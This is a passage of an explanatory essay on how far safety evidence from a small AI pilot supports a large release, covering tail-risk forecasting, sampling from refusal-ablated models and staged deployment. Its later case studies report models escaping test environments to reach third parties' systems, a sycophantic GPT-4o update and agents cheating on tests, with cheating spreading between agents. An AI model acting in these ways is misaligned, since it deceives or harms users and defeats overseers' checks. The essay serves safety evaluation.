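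Schwarzer and Niekum also prove, for two standard measures of the overall difference between populations, that no limit on that difference can rule this out. In their example, the deployment differs from the sampled population in only about two queries out of *N*, yet its worst case is worse by any amount they choose. A developer therefore can't justify the forecast by showing that its volunteers resemble the public on average.

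A limit on the tail itself would help. If risky queries above any high score are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the sampled population, the developer can run the forecast for ρ*N* queries instead of *N*. The ratio ρ plays much the same role as the selection ratio Λ. With ρ = 10, the developer would read the line at 300 million requests, and the forecast for the riskiest request would rise from 28% to 42%. This adjustment corrects for selection but not for the other errors, so the result still isn't a confidence bound. As before, no finite ratio works for the uncovered share.

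The forecast also fails on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 English prompts that WildChat's moderation data marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Forecasts from samples of 44 prompts were too low for all eleven. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

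The sample has only 44 prompts, and these error factors come from the worst deployment size for each model, so they aren't typical. The first word of a reply is a crude measure of harm. But the prompts came from real users, and the sample and deployment sets were drawn from the same collection. A pilot sample that wasn't chosen at random would add selection error to the errors reported here.

A developer also cannot correct the forecast by always raising it. In another analysis of WildChat, with samples of 5,000 and deployments of 50,000, average forecasts were too high for four of five scores, including the length of the reply and the toxicity of the prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that these scores have a ceiling, in which case the line would keep rising after the real scores had levelled off.

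### Training a model to be predictable

If a model's behaviour on common queries is little guide to its behaviour on rare ones, a better formula will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small sample and a larger deployment set, fit the line to the sample, and adjust the model to reduce the gap between the forecast and the worst scores in the deployment set.

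Training of this kind can go wrong because a model can become more predictable by failing more often in the way the line predicts. In one early run without a safeguard, the average squared error of the forecast fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise a query's risk score.

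The main test with a language model was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. Schwarzer and Niekum built the prompts so that a sample of 44 would usually contain none of the strongest attacks and a deployment of 891 would usually contain at least one. Training cut the squared error for new passwords by a factor of about 60. The forecast probability was typically off by a factor of about 57 before training and about 1.8 after. Ordinary safety training, a statistical correction of the forecast, and the two together each cut the squared error by less than a factor of 6.

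These results are less useful than they look, because the new training and ordinary safety training both lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, making leaks too unlikely to need an accurate forecast. In a second test, a simulated agent had to avoid traps on a grid. The new training improved the forecast by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for high reward improved it by a factor of 15. The new training had a clear advantage only after a statistical correction to both.

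A version that tries to change the model as little as possible is probably more relevant to a safety case. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Earlier attempts on the WildChat prompts left the models replying mostly in asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count the improved forecasts from those runs as evidence.

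Another experiment used a deliberately unrepresentative sample, drawn only from the mildest family of password attacks, while the deployment set came from the other families. Before training, the squared error was more than four times as large as with matched sets. Training still reduced it by a factor of nearly 60. But the training used examples of the stronger attacks, and a developer with plenty of examples of what its later users will do would have less need for a forecast. Training also changes the model, so the developer would have to do it before the pilot for the volunteers' sessions to count as evidence about the released version.

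### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe version

All these forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, and measuring those by repetition takes many attempts. In the worked example, the tenth-riskiest request fails once in 10,000 attempts, so 500 attempts would show no failure 95% of the time. The developer has 3,000 requests to measure.

Importance sampling reduces this cost. The idea is to sample from a different source in which the rare event is common, and then give each result less weight to compensate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use an unsafe version of the model under test as the source. For a fixed query, they draw *k* replies from the unsafe version and compute

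estimate = (1/*k*) · Σ *h* · (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

where *h* is 1 if a judge finds the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose that half of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, and the estimate is 250/5,000/500, or one in 10,000.

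The unsafe version has to fail often and in the same ways as the original. If it writes replies the original would almost never write, most of the weights will be close to zero and a few large ones will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues create the unsafe version by partly removing a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to refusing. They can also blend the unsafe version's word probabilities with the original's, or let the original take over after the first few words. An automatic search then chooses the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

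They tested this on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, using five small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply to each. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling generally produced estimates that agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

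An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), also found importance sampling efficient when used to choose inputs for small models. Importance sampling tended to beat methods that extrapolate from ordinary samples, and both beat plain random sampling. Schwarzer and Niekum still prefer extrapolation for severe failures, because importance sampling works by causing many of them, which may be dangerous even in a test. An unsafe version of the volunteers' assistant could be run only against simulated bank accounts.

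The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which a company building on another firm's model usually lacks. The judge is a language model and can be wrong. A version that no longer refuses harmful requests is suited to measuring misuse. But to estimate how often the assistant misreads an account number, the developer would need another way to produce a version that makes that mistake more often.

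### Risk for which queries?

An accurate estimate for one query may be a poor guide to another, even one with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million attempts with the original wording and 19% of the time with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

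Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every original request must have had versions in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings. It didn't include new kinds of request, which are the main worry when moving from volunteers to the public. Angell and colleagues say a valuable next step would be to model what ordinary users ask and estimate failure rates from that.

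*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour across many prompts without access to the model's internals. Its program draws prompts from a mathematically defined distribution, keeps those with the worst results, generates variations on them, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour that occurs about once in 1,000 prompts. The paper uses as few as 200 test runs to estimate how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies.

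The resulting probability applies to prompts that the program assembled from another model's vocabulary, which isn't how people write prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore call their figures "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as deployment rates. The figures are useful for comparing two models on the same prompts, but the developer would still need the operational profile to turn them into a failure rate for 30 million sessions.

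## Can engineering evidence and stepwise release make up for a small pilot?

A developer usually has evidence about its system besides the pilot. It may have tested the assistant in simulation for months, limited its permissions, and added a separate program that asks the user to confirm every payment. The developer can include this engineering evidence in the calculation as its belief about the failure rate before the pilot. It can also release the assistant in stages instead of going straight from 100 volunteers to 30 million sessions, so that each decision requires a prediction about only the next stage.

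### A neutral prior can mislead

Bayesian inference takes a prior distribution over failure rates and updates it with the pilot's results. A developer that wanted to look neutral could treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible (a uniform prior). After *n* sessions without a failure, the probability of none in the next *m* is then

∫(1 − *p*)^(*n* + *m*) d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

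with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 3,000 clean sessions, the developer can be 90% confident about only the next 333. The chance of getting through the whole release without a serious failure is about one in 10,000.

Now suppose the developer believes, from its engineering work, that the assistant has a 50% chance of having no fault that could cause a serious failure. It keeps the uniform prior for the other 50%. After the same 3,000 clean sessions, the chance of no serious failure in the entire release is 99.97%, even though the uniform prior looks cautious because it implies that a faulty assistant would fail in half its sessions on average.

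That confidence comes from the uniform prior, not the pilot. Under that prior, nearly all faulty assistants fail often enough that the pilot would have exposed them, so a clean pilot leaves the fault-free assistant as almost the only candidate. The danger is a failure rate too low for the pilot to detect but high enough to matter in the release, and the prior gives a faulty assistant only a 0.01% chance of a rate below one in 10,000.

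Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn against this uniform prior and show how to find the worst prior that fits the stated belief. If the developer starts with a 50% belief that the assistant is fault-free, the worst prior gives a 17% chance of a failure in the next 3,000 sessions, while the uniform prior gives a chance of about 1 in 6,000. The chance of no failure over the whole release is 99.97% under the uniform prior but about 50% under the worst one, which matches the developer's belief before the pilot.

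### Stating only what can be defended

This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) because experts can rarely justify a whole prior distribution. An expert might defend one statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the most pessimistic answer to the question at hand.

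Before the pilot, the worst prior puts 80% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 and the other 20% on an assistant that fails every time. The expected failure rate is then about 20%, which is too high to be useful. To get it down to one in 1,000 without testing, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Clean sessions quickly rule out an assistant that always fails. Let *y* be the claimed rate and *x* the remaining doubt, here 20%. After *n* clean sessions the worst prior still has two points, *y* and a higher rate *z*, and the expected failure rate is

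[(1 − *x*) · *y* · (1 − *y*)^*n* + *x* · *z* · (1 − *z*)^*n*] / [(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)^*n* + *x*(1 − *z*)^*n*]

with *z* chosen to make this as large as possible. If *z* is very high, the clean sessions make it implausible, and if it is very low, it does little harm. The product *z*(1 − *z*)^*n* is largest when *z* is about 1/*n*, where it comes to about 0.37/*n*. With 20% doubt against 80% belief, the doubt therefore adds roughly 0.25 · 0.37/*n*, or 0.09/*n*, to the expected rate.

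After 1,000 clean sessions, that is about 0.00009. Adding the claimed rate of 0.00001 gives about one in 10,000, ten times the rate the expert was 80% confident in. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, report the same result for 1,000 accident-free demands, where a demand is any occasion when the system has to act, such as a flight or a session. For the pilot's 3,000 sessions, the exact calculation gives one in 26,000, or about 1,100 expected failures in the release, about three-quarters of which come from the doubt.

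The same paper gives a starker example. Engineers are 99% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion demands, and sure that it fails no more than once in 1,000 even if they are wrong. The expected rate in early operation could then be

0.99 · 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 · 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Claiming one in a trillion with the same 99% confidence would change almost nothing.

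A developer usually gains more by reducing doubt about its claim than by making the claim stronger. If the assistant's developer claimed one in 10 million instead of one in 100,000, still with 80% confidence, the expected rate after the pilot would improve only from one in 26,000 to one in 35,000. If it kept the original claim but raised its confidence to 98%, the expected rate would be one in 80,000.

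These figures are averages over the developer's uncertainty, not 95% bounds, so the 1,100 failures can't replace the 30,000 computed from the pilot alone. They are also valid only if the sessions are representative and the reviewers miss nothing. The method can't bring the expected rate below *y*, however long the clean record, because its calculation never treats the system as better than the expert claimed.

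The developer also has to find the worst-case prior separately for each quantity it reports. The prior with a 20% chance of certain failure is the worst one before the pilot, but a single clean session rules out certain failure and leaves the developer fully convinced of its own claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show that the worst prior for an expected failure rate can be too optimistic for a confidence bound, and vice versa.

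### What could justify the belief?

The 80% figure needs its own justification. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing it on the record of earlier products from the same process and on evidence about what share of faults the verification steps usually catch. They distrust unaided expert judgement. Weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they soon learn whether they were right, but an expert in critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

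Some very expensive engineering has gone badly wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) recall that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Their 2024 paper recommends that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and by how much. An AI developer could start with its own earlier claims about released models.

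Strong beliefs are easier to defend for simple components. In the early 1990s, the software protecting Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount that experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim was possible for the simpler hardware system that backed up the software. Later testing supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence.

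For the assistant, the equivalent might be an ordinary program that blocks any payment to a new account until the user confirms it. Engineers can verify this program much more thoroughly than a language model. But its value also depends on which mistakes the model makes, because a user may well confirm a wrong payment that looks plausible. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that the safety subsystems of a self-driving car become more or less likely to succeed as the learned part of the system changes.

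They also show how much the prior changes Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death. Someone with 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles. With only 10% prior confidence, the conservative method requires 476 million, so engineering evidence this weak doesn't shorten the test.

### The confidence horizon

When the pilot ends, a developer needs enough confidence to permit the next stage, not the whole release. If that stage goes well, the larger record can justify a larger stage after it. In their 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues call the amount of further operation that a clean record can support the confidence horizon. If the chance of no failure has to be at least 90%, the horizon is the largest number of further sessions for which the worst-case prediction of that chance is still at least 90%.

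If an assessor assigns some probability to the system being fault-free, the horizon is a fixed multiple *k* of the clean operation so far. When that probability is 80%, *k* is about 3 at 90% confidence. The next table applies this to the pilot, treating its 3,000 sessions as representative. "Effectively never fails" means a failure rate so low that it adds almost no risk over the sessions in question.

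| Belief before the pilot | Further sessions with 90% confidence of no failure |
|---|---|
| Every failure rate is equally plausible | 333 |
| 80% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000 | about 3,800 |
| 80% confident that the assistant effectively never fails | about 9,000 |
| 89% confident that the assistant effectively never fails | about 300,000 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the developer was already 89% confident of no failure over any number of sessions and the pilot had to add only one percentage point. Bishop and colleagues say that when the horizon is much longer than the record, most of the confidence comes from the prior.

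With an 80% belief and a *k* of 3, after each clean stage the next can be three times as large as everything before it. The total would go from 3,000 sessions to 12,000, then 48,000, and would pass 30 million at the seventh stage. If the belief is sound, the overall risk of a failure is at most 20%, because there is an 80% chance that the assistant effectively never fails. Treating the seven stages as independent 10% risks would wrongly give 52%.

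That belief requires a very low failure rate. One in 10 million would be low enough to ignore over the next 9,000 sessions, but even one in 300 million would be too high over the entire release. If the developer can defend only a rate of one in 100,000, its horizon can never exceed about 10,500 sessions, however long the clean record. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much prior confidence that a car sold for use on public roads is fault-free if its driving software is machine-learned. They recommend the method for the early operation of such systems, and for the whole life of simpler ones in controlled settings, such as trucks in a mine.

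The developer also has to convert the horizon into calendar time. With a *k* of 3 and a constant number of users, a clean year supports three more. If the developer adds the same number of new users every month, total use grows with the square of time, and a clean year supports only √(*k* + 1) − 1 more years, which is one. If use doubles every month, the horizon is two months, no matter how long the product has been running. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a fourfold increase in vehicle production after five years immediately cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5.

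Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think that aircraft certification works this way. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million. No test programme could justify a prediction over that many flights. But to certify a new type, regulators need confidence only about the first six months or so, when just a few aircraft are flying. Six months without failures then support the next six with a larger fleet. They present this as a theory of why certification succeeds, and propose asking certifiers whether they find it plausible and what numbers they would put into it.

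An AI developer could adopt the same logic but would lack some of the conditions that make it credible. Aircraft types enter service slowly, whereas a software company can release an assistant to millions of people overnight and reach the end of its horizon before anyone has reported a problem.

### Each stage brings different users

The horizon calculation requires past and future sessions to have the same mix of characteristics that affect failure. Bishop and colleagues warn against predicting winter driving from summer tests, and note that one test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a fleet will operate. A staged release usually breaks this condition on purpose by starting with trusted testers and then admitting people who are less and less like them.

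If the selection ratio Λ is 10, meaning that failures are ten times as common among the next stage's users as among the volunteers, 3,000 clean volunteer sessions count as only about 300 sessions with the next stage's users. The horizon then shrinks from 9,000 sessions to 900. The earlier corrections for repeat users and for reviewers who detect 80% of failures shrink it further, to about 185. So even a developer that is 80% confident its assistant effectively never fails could justify fewer new sessions than seven of its volunteers completed between them.

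Whether the release can recover from this depends on how the developer picks the later users. Suppose Λ is 10 between the pilot and the first stage, but the developer chooses everyone after the pilot at random from the people who will eventually get the assistant. Each stage is then a fair sample for the next, and the total can again quadruple at each stage. Ignoring the other corrections, the release would take nine stages instead of seven.

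If each stage's users are instead ten times as likely to run into failures as the users before them, the first stage could have 900 sessions, the second 360 and the third 144. The stages keep shrinking, and the total never exceeds 4,500. In general, the stages can grow only if the selection ratio between each stage and the next is below *k* + 1, which is 4 in this example. Expanding step by step from the most careful users to the least careful may therefore never produce enough evidence for the full release, even if nothing goes wrong.

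Non-random selection of pilot users weakens the evidence from a clean record more than it weakens the belief that the design has no faults. A failure rate depends on how people use a system, but Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a fault-free product stays fault-free for new users who make the same range of demands. A fault-free payment block would therefore also work for novices who make those demands. Sessions outside that range, such as requests in a language the engineers never considered, still belong to the uncovered share.

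A developer can also deliberately make a pilot harder than ordinary use. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes tests that include more of the demands on which a system is likely to fail. The failure rate in such a test should be at least as high as in ordinary use, so a test without failures is conservative evidence about the release. If the pilot's volunteers had made payments in half their sessions, compared with a tenth for later users, a shortage of payments in the pilot would no longer weaken the safety case. The developer could still be wrong about which sessions are hard, and the paper accounts for that doubt with a separate probability.

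### When a long clean record lowers confidence

The usual calculation assumes that one session's outcome doesn't affect the next. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model an assessor's doubt about this assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that a failure follows another failure.

In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system's failure rate is at most one in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below one in 10,000. If the assessor allows some chance that successive outcomes are positively correlated, confidence first rises and then falls as failure-free tests accumulate. This is because a very long run without failure may mean that the test cases were all easy in the same way, or that the procedure for detecting failures is not working.

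Confidence doesn't fall if the assessor also thinks the system may be fault-free, but it levels off below 100%. With a 70% belief in a fault-free system and a 10% chance of positive correlation, the paper's formula gives a ceiling of 87.5%. In some scenarios, a few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they show that the tests don't all pass or fail together.

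This is partly a product of the worst-case method, which favors the correlated explanation as far as the evidence allows. It still supports the ordinary precaution of spending part of the budget on varied users and planted failures instead of more sessions from the same 100 people. It does not imply that developers should stop testing early or hope for failures.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version or setting

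The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are the same as before. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, because a small change rarely ruins a system and the old record is still relevant. Few AI developers could meet the condition, since they update their products so often.

The developer can instead state how confident it is that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues work this out for a self-driving car that moves to a second city after driving the 69 million clean miles it needed in the first. The same calculation applies to a new software version. If the developer were certain that the second city was no more dangerous, the car would need no further miles. With 99% confidence, it would need about 19 million more, over a quarter of the original distance.

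With 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, far more than the 69 million for a fresh start. This is because the fresh start also assumes 90% confidence in the car's design for the new city, while the comparison replaces this with a weaker belief that the second city is no worse than the first. Zhao and colleagues advise against discarding evidence but suggest comparing the results with and without it.

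Past a certain point, additional clean miles in the first city increase the number required in the second, because if the first city looks extremely safe, the remaining doubt concentrates on the possibility that the second isn't. The same effect eventually appears in Salako and colleagues' calculations, which let the assessor hold the design belief about both situations. They also find that similar-sounding statements of improvement can support quite different claims, and call it unethical and dangerous to choose a statement because it gives the most favourable result.

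Changes in the mix of use need similar care. Bishop and colleagues mention two approaches, which are to monitor the change and update the prediction, or to make the prediction more pessimistic so that it still holds when use changes. In 2017, Bishop and Povyakalo took the second approach and derived a conservative confidence bound for systems whose test profile differs from their operational profile. In a staged release, a developer could do both by widening the bound before each stage and then checking which tasks the new users bring.

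### What to fix before the first stage

A developer that decides after each stage how cautious to be can always find a reason to continue. The safety case should therefore set three rules in advance.

The developer should state the design belief, the confidence it requires for each stage, and the selection ratio it assumes between one stage and the next. Together these determine the maximum number of sessions in each stage. The developer should cap sessions as well as users, because a few heavy users can reach that maximum early. A session should count as clean only after enough time has passed for a failure to have come to light. For example, if people usually notice a wrong payment on their monthly statement, last week's sessions should not be counted yet.

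**Stopping rule.** One serious failure eliminates any belief that the assistant is fault-free, and with it the horizon that depends on that belief. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this right, since the normal response to such a failure is to withdraw the product and repair it, or to show that the design wasn't at fault. But a failure doesn't prove that the rate is unacceptable. If the developer can tolerate one serious failure in 100,000 sessions, an assistant that exactly meets this standard has a 10% chance of failing within about 10,000 sessions and a 50% chance within about 70,000. The rule should specify who investigates, whether existing users keep access, and how many clean sessions the repaired version needs. Littlewood and Wright studied that last question for safety-critical software, where a failure ends the test and engineers must remove the fault before testing resumes. If the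 safety case claims a limited number of failures instead of none, it should set a limit for each stage before the stage begins.

The developer should list the updates that reset the count of clean sessions to zero. A new underlying model, wider permissions or a change to the payment block should probably be on the list. For smaller changes, the developer could keep the old record if it states how confident it is that the new version is no worse and adds enough clean sessions to cover the remaining doubt. A history of steady improvement isn't enough to justify that confidence because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a trend fitted to earlier versions won't show that the latest update made things worse until the next failure occurs.

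## When does extrapolation from a pilot fail?

Most documented failures of extrapolation are known because a trial looked good and something then went wrong. Few people write up a pilot whose forecast held, so a developer can't use the documented failures to estimate how often extrapolation fails. They are more useful for working out which assumptions a larger pilot would have tested and which needed a different kind of check.

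### Sites that suited the programme

The American company Opower mails households a report comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2012) analysed 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites, with 508,295 households, to predict that a national programme would cut electricity use by about 1.7% in its first year. When he used the same data to predict savings at the 101 later sites, the forecast was too high by 0.40 or 0.64 percentage points, depending on the method, or roughly a third to a half of the 1.31% average saving across all 111 sites.

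Each site assigned its households to the reports at random, so its own estimate was sound, but the order in which sites joined was far from random. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more eager to sign up, and their customers responded more. Many utilities began with heavy users, who had more to save, and added other customers later. Investor-owned utilities, which tended to get smaller savings, mostly waited until others had shown the reports worked.

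Allcott tried to correct for recorded differences such as electric heating and house size, but the predicted savings at individual later sites were not positively correlated with actual savings. As in the vaccination surveys, adjusting for known traits did not remove the selection bias.

More households at the same ten sites would not have helped. Savings varied between sites with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so ten sites drawn at random would typically have missed the average by about 0.45/√10, or 0.14 points, even with millions of households in each. The actual error was about three to four and a half times that, which is hard to attribute to chance. More sites recruited in the same way would have reduced the error only slowly, and Allcott doubts that even all 111 sites allow an unbiased national forecast.

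One warning sign was an earlier experiment on about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, which had found effects three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites. The savings had therefore already shrunk once as the idea spread. Comparing the first utilities with the rest of the country would also have shown that they were unusual, but not how much this affected the savings. To measure that, Opower would have had to persuade a few randomly chosen utilities to take part.

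The main finding of the early trials was correct, since the reports saved electricity at all 111 sites. Starting with the most responsive customers was also sensible for a company that couldn't serve everyone at once.

Selection of this kind can hide harm as well as exaggerate benefits. Allcott describes two large 1990s trials of surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. After they found the operation effective, its use nearly doubled, and a broader study found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. A developer that pilots its assistant at companies with tidy records and good IT departments could similarly underestimate the harm it would cause elsewhere.

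### An event too rare for the trial

In August 1998, American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials before approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. A difference this small could easily have been due to chance. By early July 1999, the national system for reporting vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of the condition, most involving illness that began within a week of a dose. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later estimates put the extra risk at about one case in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

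At that rate, the trials would have contained about one extra case. Five cases in 10,054 give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about one in 960, so the trials could not have ruled out a risk of one in 10,000.

These were large trials by the standards of drug development. The international guideline ICH E1, from 1994, covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening, and doesn't apply to vaccines. It recommends that about 1,500 people take such a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, if none of 1,500 people has a given side effect, the 95% upper bound on its rate is one in 500. For 100 people, the bound is 3%. A side effect that affects one person in 10,000 would be absent from a group of 1,500 about 86% of the time. The guideline states that trials aren't expected to characterise events rarer than about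 one in 1,000.

More data of the same kind would have helped with RotaShield. The main trials of the next two rotavirus vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants, largely to look for a risk of intussusception like RotaShield's. Even those trials were too small to rule out a smaller risk, and monitoring after approval later linked the vaccines to roughly one to five extra cases per 100,000 infants.

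The RotaShield trials did establish that the vaccine prevented most severe rotavirus disease. Because of the five cases of intussusception, officials listed the condition on the label and asked for monitoring, which found the problem in less than a year. Some doctors questioned whether a risk of one in 10,000 justified abandoning the vaccine in countries where rotavirus killed many children.

An AI developer can copy the monitoring, but it may work less well for harms that are harder to notice or trace. Intussusception is distinctive, usually brings a child to hospital, and in these cases came soon after the dose. But if an assistant enters the wrong figure in someone's tax return and nobody notices, the user may never connect the resulting fine with the assistant.

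### A user test that measured the wrong thing

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, the company had run an A/B test, which assigns some users at random to the new version and compares them with users of the old one, and the users who got the update seemed to like it.

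Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so it was reasonable to conclude that the update caused the better results. But those results were thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a flattering model may do well on all of them. OpenAI had also added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned to earn approval.

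A larger test would have measured users' approval of GPT‑4o more precisely, but it still could not have detected sycophancy, however often it occurred, because none of the pre-launch evaluations tracked it. Sample size was hardly the obstacle, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Reviewers could have read a random sample of conversations from both test groups and counted how often the model endorsed a plainly reckless plan. They would have needed to define the failure in writing first, which is harder than counting clicks but doesn't require many users.

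Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI now thinks it was wrong to overrule them. Their unease is easy to overweight in hindsight, because some were more concerned about tone and style, none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and a company that cancelled every launch some expert disliked would release very little. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations and allowing doubts about behaviour to block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early test phase. The participants will be self-selected volunteers, but they can describe problems that a thumbs-up button can't record.

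### A list with a gap in it

Even a random sample can represent only the list it was drawn from, called the sampling frame. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and reached another company's systems. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have obtained internet access. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems.

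Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many, and the search missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

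Reading the original 141,006 runs more carefully could not have revealed the fourth incident, because the missing set was in the share those runs did not cover. The larger search helped because it went beyond those runs, and it was large mostly because no one knew where to look.

Anthropic could have tested the list with a much smaller check. If it had a separate record of runs that reached the internet, such as network logs, it could have drawn 59 of those runs at random. If all 59 were on the list, it could have been 95% confident that the list included at least 95% of the runs in that record. This works only if the record does not share the list's gap. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how a record of this kind led to a discovery at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. Nobody found that models had been acting against real people until the institute's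 security team noticed unusual data transfers during an evaluation.

The wider search has a similar weakness, since anything the first pass missed never reached the second. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but with only four incidents the lower 95% bound on its sensitivity is just 47%. That bound is valid only if undiscovered incidents resemble the known ones.

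The first scan still found three real incidents and let Anthropic disclose them within nine days. Speed was one reason for relying on an automated search. A developer reviewing a pilot usually has more time and should check whether the database includes sessions that crashed, timed out or ran through an older version of the app, because those may well be the sessions where something went wrong.

### Failures that spread between sessions

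The correction for repeat users accounted for similarities among each volunteer's sessions but treated different volunteers' sessions as independent. That assumption fails if AI agents can read one another's work.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

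With numbers like these, the failure rate depends on the size of the team. If each agent has a 4% chance of cheating while the shared record contains no cheating, five agents have an 18% chance of producing at least one cheat, and 50 agents have an 87% chance. If the record then shows that cheat as accepted, nearly every agent that reads it may cheat too. The same reasoning applies to much rarer failures. If an assistant working alone fails once in 10,000 sessions, a pilot of 3,000 isolated sessions has a 74% chance of showing no failures, but a memory shared by 30,000 sessions has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure for others to copy.

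Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, and planted a cheater in each network. No work was marked as accepted. On one problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

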